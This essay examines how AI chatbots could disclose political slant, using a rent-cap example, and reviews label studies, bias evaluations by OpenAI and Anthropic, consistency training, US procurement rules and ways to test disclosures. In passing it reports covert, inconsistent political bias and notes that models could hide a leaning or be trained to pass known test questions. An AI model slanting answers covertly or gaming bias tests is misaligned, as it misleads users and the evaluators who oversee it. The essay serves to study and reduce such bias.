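The best-documented harm is that people resist a sound argument because of its label. A tenant who sees "free-market economics" might reject the point that a strict rent cap leaves landlords less money for repairs, even if it's true of the building in question. DiGiuseppe and Robison observed something close to this, though their participants argued back rather than ignoring the chatbot. A study by He and colleagues found a related effect. People's trust in true headlines from the other political side rose less when the chatbot that confirmed them also seemed politically distant.

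A label can also make an agreed fact look like a partisan opinion. If tenants and landlords both accept that the city's vacancy rate is 3.1%, calling the figure "the landlords' view" would invite a needless dispute. The economics experiment is partial evidence of this harm, because the notices made arguments for positions that most academic economists share less persuasive. But the researchers asked participants whether ChatGPT was biased, not whether they considered the economists' consensus partisan.

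There is less evidence that labels lead people to accept weak arguments from their own side. For example, a landlord might believe that rent caps always empty a city's buildings just because the claim is labelled "property owners' view". None of these experiments gave people a weak argument labelled as coming from their own side. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people's ratings of headlines from their own side fell sharply when ChatGPT labelled them inaccurate. That suggests political loyalty has limits, at least when a claim is also plainly labelled false.

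Readers might also take a label as proof of honesty. If the landlords' chatbot labels its answer "a market-oriented perspective", a reader may assume that there is nothing else to disclose and not suspect the instruction behind the answer. Nobody observed this in the experiments above. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing the chatbot's instructions made people like it about 5 points less on a 100-point scale, but those instructions were damning, and a milder disclosure might increase trust instead. A paper by He and colleagues cites research on a similar mistake, in which people assume that false content is true because it has no warning label. Similarly, labelling only some answers could make the unlabelled ones look neutral.

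A wrong label can mislead people about a political camp even if it doesn't change their own opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot, and randomly varied which party it claimed to support and whether it agreed with them on an issue. People whose chatbot agreed with them and claimed to support the other party placed that party about 11 points closer to their own position than people whose chatbot agreed with them and claimed to support their own party. They also felt warmer towards the other party, but their own positions didn't change.

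Kim and colleagues see this as a possible way to reduce hostility between parties. But participants drew conclusions about millions of voters from the chatbot's party label, which the researchers had made up and assigned at random. These particular effects had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least four weeks later, though they might last in people who see such labels every day.

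## Which forms of disclosure can be checked?

A wrong label can turn readers against sound advice or give them a false idea of what a party believes, so somebody needs to be able to catch it. Who can do so depends on the design. The resident who asks a chatbot about rent caps could get a disclosure of any of these four designs:

| Design | What it claims | Who can check it | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
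| The model labels its own answer | The camp, cause or leaning behind the answer | Readers for the camp, but only someone who can rerun the model for the cause | The label repeats the answer's blind spot |
| A separate system labels the answer | The stance or camp of the text | Anyone with the text and the definitions | It misses influences that leave no trace in the text |
| The answer reports the views of named parties or authors | These parties hold these views | Anyone who can read their statements | It leaves a party out or misstates its view |
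| The developer publishes a standing account | The model's aims and usual behaviour | Outsiders, if they can repeat the tests | It doesn't cover the deployer's instructions |

### Labels written by a model

A developer can add self-labelling with one line in the system prompt, such as "After answering a contested question, name the camp that holds this view." Readers can check for themselves whether that camp holds the view. If the label also attributes the answer to the model's instructions, usually only the business that deployed the chatbot can test this, by changing the instructions and running the model again.

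A self-label also tends to share the answer's faults. A model that treats a market-friendly answer about rents as neutral will write that answer and then label it neutral. Asking the model to reflect on its position may not help. In a company blog post about using AI to analyse interviews, Causal Map (2025) warns that an AI will describe its positionality plausibly but has very little insight into its own workings.

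A separate labeller, preferably from another company, is less likely to have the same blind spot as the model that wrote the answer. It can label the answer without being told who asked the question, and anyone can give it the same text and compare the results. But because it is given only the text, it can report that an answer opposes strict rent caps, but not that a landlords' association asked for that answer.

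It can also miss a slant that appears only across several answers. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this "covert political bias". Its main example is a pair of GPT-5.5 answers that might each look reasonable alone. The model responded to a request to criticise Christianity with a long list of harms. When asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and extremist movements instead.

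A labeller could catch this by also asking the chatbot the opposite question and comparing the two answers. On rents, for example, it would ask for the best case for a cap and the best case against one. The label would then describe how the model tends to answer more than the specific answer the reader sees, and each label would require at least one extra answer.

People can also do the labelling. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes work by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who found that users overwhelmingly perceived left-leaning slants in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted them. Perceived slant is worth measuring, but it can differ from actual slant, because readers may see an accurate answer as biased if it contradicts their side.

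### Answers built from other people's statements

A chatbot can report what identifiable people think, as Caulfield's "no answers from nowhere" rule requires, instead of labelling its own view. In an early attempt, *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on about 100,000 comments from smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Candidates for the national parliament had written the comments on some 200 political questions.

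ChatGPT was first told to answer as a member of each of the four parties in the Swiss government. When asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunity, it said yes for all four in almost the same words, even though the real parties disagree on the question.

Each training example paired two comments on the same question in the same language. One came from the party named in the prompt and the other from a different party. Training made the first comment more likely, and added a penalty that depended on both:

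penalty = log(1 + odds of the other party's comment ÷ odds of the named party's comment)

If the model rates both comments as equally likely, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. If it rates the named party's comment as four times as likely as the other, the penalty falls to about 0.22. The model therefore learns what distinguishes the parties as well as how candidates write in general.

After training, the model answered for the centre-right FDP that the cantons are responsible for schools. Its answers for different parties shared about half as many words with each other as ChatGPT's had. The trained model scored 0.64 on MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated text resembles human text. ChatGPT scored 0.24 without examples and 0.49 with them. But MAUVE compares whole collections, so it wouldn't necessarily detect a model that wrote convincing comments for the wrong parties.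 Copying the candidates' terse style may also raise the score.

The human evaluation tested accuracy more directly. People preferred the trained model's comments in about 60% of comparisons. They preferred them in 60% of the 35 comparisons they decided on accuracy and 44% of the 27 they decided on nuance. Neither of these last two results is clearly different from an even split.

To produce an overview, Stammbach and colleagues had the trained model write an answer for each party and GPT-4o summarise the answers. The overview names the parties, so a reader can check it against their published positions. But no party wrote the sentences. "The cantons are responsible for providing schools" is a prediction of what an FDP candidate would write, and the label "FDP" makes it look like a report of what one actually wrote. Smartvote lets users read the candidates' comments, so a system that retrieved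 and quoted those comments would be easier to check.

Another risk is that GPT-4o's summary could give one party's view more space or more sympathetic wording. Somebody also has to decide whose views to include. Switzerland has a short list of governing parties, but a city's rent debate has no such list, so a system could easily leave out the tenants.

### Accounts that developers publish

In 2025, Conti and Seele proposed positionality statements for AI, which fits the argument that every model answers from a position. A statement of background is hard to check because it is hard to get wrong. "American raters and English-language web text shaped this model" is probably true of many chatbots, and the resident can't tell from it which way the answer on rents leans.

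OpenAI and Anthropic publish more testable disclosures, which describe how their models should behave and report measurements of how they do behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour. One of the Spec's principles is that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports a test of that aim. It has about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles, from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking for five faults:

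- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are legitimate
- refusing to engage without a valid reason.

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal questions made answers less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did.

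OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones if one response in 100 were political, and 10% if one in 1,000 were. OpenAI acknowledges that the low rate partly reflects how rare politically slanted questions are, but doesn't say what share of responses are political. The test also excludes web search, where the choice of sources can introduce slant.

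Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair are for the same kind of help but are written from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two responses are equally helpful and detailed. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, while the other four models ranged from 66% for Llama 4 to 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic ran Claude with its system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and it found that system prompts can noticeably affect the results.

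Claude graded its own answers, so Anthropic also tried GPT-5 as a grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with people. Models may apply the definition more consistently, or they may overlook the same things. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest disagreement was over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

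Outsiders can check Anthropic's figures more easily than OpenAI's. Anthropic released its dataset and grading prompts, whereas OpenAI's post gives ten sample questions and a simplified version of the grader's instructions.

Neither company's headline score shows which way its chatbot leans, though. An even-handedness score of 94% doesn't show which side got the worse response in the remaining cases, and a bias score of 0.1 could come from errors on either side. A reader who wants to know whether the chatbot leans left would learn more from a separate score for each side.

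One of Anthropic's training goals is also in tension with disclosure. Since early 2024 the company has trained models on written character traits, including a wish to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal." This training may remove a leaning, leaving none to declare, or it may remove only the recognisable signs, making the leaning harder for readers and labellers to detect. A test that compares paired answers can better distinguish these outcomes than one that looks for partisan vocabulary.

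A standing account also covers only the product the developer tested. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy, so the landlords' association could truthfully cite the 94% even if its own instruction slanted every answer. The scores also go out of date. In an April 2026 update on elections, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the US midterms, respectively. These figures measure how often the models looked for current information, not whether they treated the parties alike.

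### What the law requires

The most direct American rule on viewpoint disclosure covers only federal purchases. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...".

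That exception makes the order partly a disclosure rule. The order instructs the budget office to let vendors show their ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. Vendors needn't hand over model weights where this can be avoided. Because the ban includes the word "intentionally", it would seem not to cover a leaning that a model picked up from web text without anyone wanting it.

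The budget office's guidance came in December 2025. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

1. an acceptable use policy
2. a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and test scores
3. resources for users, such as tutorials
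4. a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles.

None of these has to state a political leaning. An agency may ask for the items that would reveal most about viewpoint if they seem necessary for its planned use. These include system prompts, the methods and results of bias tests, changes made by a reseller, and changes made to comply with foreign regulations. Agencies may also ask about features that make a model cite its sources or otherwise show where its outputs came from. The vendor gives all this to the agency, and the guidance doesn't require the agency to publish it.

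The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and agencies have applied it differently. A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) goes further than the budget office's minimum. It requires contractors to test for ideological bias (using paired prompts where feasible), verify compliance every year, and provide information about system prompts if the government asks.

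The same clause says that, by default, a system "will not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." It doesn't repeat the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see. A chatbot that openly declared a market-friendly leaning could therefore satisfy the order and still breach an Energy Department contract.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, moved the other way. Its June 2026 draft, as the law firm Venable (2026) quotes it, banned contractors from embedding ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents or system prompts. Technology companies objected to the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). The final version mostly dropped the term and the ban (Will, *GSA issued an AI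 acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factually and acknowledge uncertainty, and must report any change that materially increases bias within seven days.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A day later the Pentagon issued a memo that treats the White House's directives as mandatory. Its templates list the documents vendors are to provide, and each part of the department can adapt them, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). So the original principles are still in force, but what a vendor has to disclose depends on the buyer.

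The European Union's AI Act covers far more than government purchases, but its transparency rules are about whether AI is involved, not which viewpoint its answers reflect. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, to mark synthetic content, and to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The landlords' chatbot could comply by stating that it is an AI, which its users probably already know. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary could help researchers study where a model's views come from, but it doesn't have to describe the content's politics.

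### Removing the slant instead

If disclosure is this difficult, developers might do better to reduce the slant. Phan and colleagues tried this in May 2026 with a method that they call Political Consistency Training. They paired subjects that play similar roles on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, and measured two things:

- Sentiment Consistency is high if the model's tone and framing are equally favourable or critical across a pair.
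- Helpfulness Consistency is high if the model gives direct, substantial answers.

Neither the sentiment score nor the helpfulness score is enough alone. A model that hedges every political answer can score well on sentiment without helping anyone, and a high helpfulness score can go to a model that misleads people on both sides by adopting whatever slant they ask for.

They trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on about 500 prompts for each goal. For the sentiment prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. It then judged where the trained model's answer fell between them, and the reward was:

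reward = reward for balance × reward for helpfulness

The balance reward is highest at the midpoint between the two model answers. Multiplying means that a perfectly balanced refusal earns nothing.

Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, both higher than any of the leading models tested scored. GPT-5.5, which was not the training judge, graded these results, so the gains don't just reflect the model learning what that judge scored highly. But both judges looked for the same 38 manipulation techniques, so the model could still have a slant that the list doesn't cover.

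Helpfulness Consistency is also a misleading name. It averages the helpfulness of individual answers without comparing the two sides. If partial help counts as half, a model that fully helps the left and doesn't help the right at all scores 50%, the same as one that partially helps both sides.

A more basic objection is that neutrality needs a standard as much as bias does. In this training, the standard is the midpoint between two answers that Gemini wrote. If Gemini's left-leaning answer on rents proposes a mild cap and its right-leaning one proposes abolishing all tenant protections, the midpoint is well to the right of where most people would put the centre. Somebody also has to choose which pairs, such as Obama and Reagan, the model should treat alike. If the two differed in some relevant respect, the training would penalise an accurate account for treating them differently.

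The choice of standard changes the results a great deal:

| Company | Anthropic's test: even-handedness | Phan and colleagues: Helpfulness Consistency | Phan and colleagues: Sentiment Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 72.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 40.5% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 71.5% (Grok 4.3) | 25.2% (Grok 4.3) |
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 76.3% (GPT-5.5) | 38.0% (GPT-5.5) |

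The newer models may be less balanced, but differences between the tests probably explain most of the gap, so a company could truthfully advertise whichever number suited it. Anthropic accepts that political bias has no agreed definition and that very different measures might give quite different results.

The law has the same problem. The law firm Baker Botts complained that GSA's March 2026 draft gave no standard for telling "ideological content" from a legitimate safety measure. If a company tests for demographic bias, as some state laws increasingly require, the government might treat that work as ideological.

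Consistency training still looks worthwhile, because a tenant and a landlord should get equally good arguments when each asks for them. But it doesn't replace disclosure. A well-balanced model will still argue one side if a deployer secretly instructs it to, and any developer who claims balance has to disclose how they measured it.

### How to test a disclosure system

Developers could test a disclosure system by planting influences they know about. For the rent question, they would run the chatbot 100 times under each of four conditions: no hidden instruction, one to argue against rent caps, one to argue for them, and an irrelevant one about spelling. The disclosure should name the political instruction when there is one and shouldn't report one when there isn't.

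Both error rates affect how far a report can be trusted. Suppose the system reports a political instruction in 70 of 100 answers when it has one and in 40 of 100 when it doesn't. If one chatbot in ten has such an instruction, only 16% of the reports will be true (0.07 ÷ 0.43). The tester should repeat the exercise with an altered housing report and with a remembered fact about the user, then with several of these influences at once.

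To check a system's claim about which camp an answer belongs to, tenants, landlords and people with no stake in the matter should label the answer without seeing the system's label, the model's name or the hidden instruction. They should be able to choose several camps or none, because many arguments about rents belong to more than one. The tester should also publish how often the readers agreed with each other, since the system's score means little without that figure.

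The tester should then reword the questions and check that the label changes only when the answer's position does. The tester should also edit some answers to reach the opposite conclusion in nearly the same words, and check that the label changes. A third set of questions could reveal that the user is a landlord or a tenant. If that changes the answer, a good disclosure would include the influence of the user's role.

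Finally, the tester should report errors separately for each side, using enough answers to compare them. Suppose the system mislabels 10% of answers in favour of caps and 20% of answers against them. With 50 answers from each side, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 24 percentage points, so the system might be equally accurate for both. With 200 from each side, the interval runs from about 3 to 17 points, which is good evidence that the system mislabels answers against caps more often. The report should also list the wrong labels, since calling a partisan answer neutral misleads readers differently from naming the wrong party.

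An outsider should run these tests and repeat them whenever the model or its instructions change. It's harder to decide whether to publish the questions. Developers can train a model to pass questions they have seen, but nobody can contest a score from secret ones, which was another of Baker Botts's complaints about the GSA draft. The tester could keep each set of questions private until the results are out, then publish it and write a new set for the next round.
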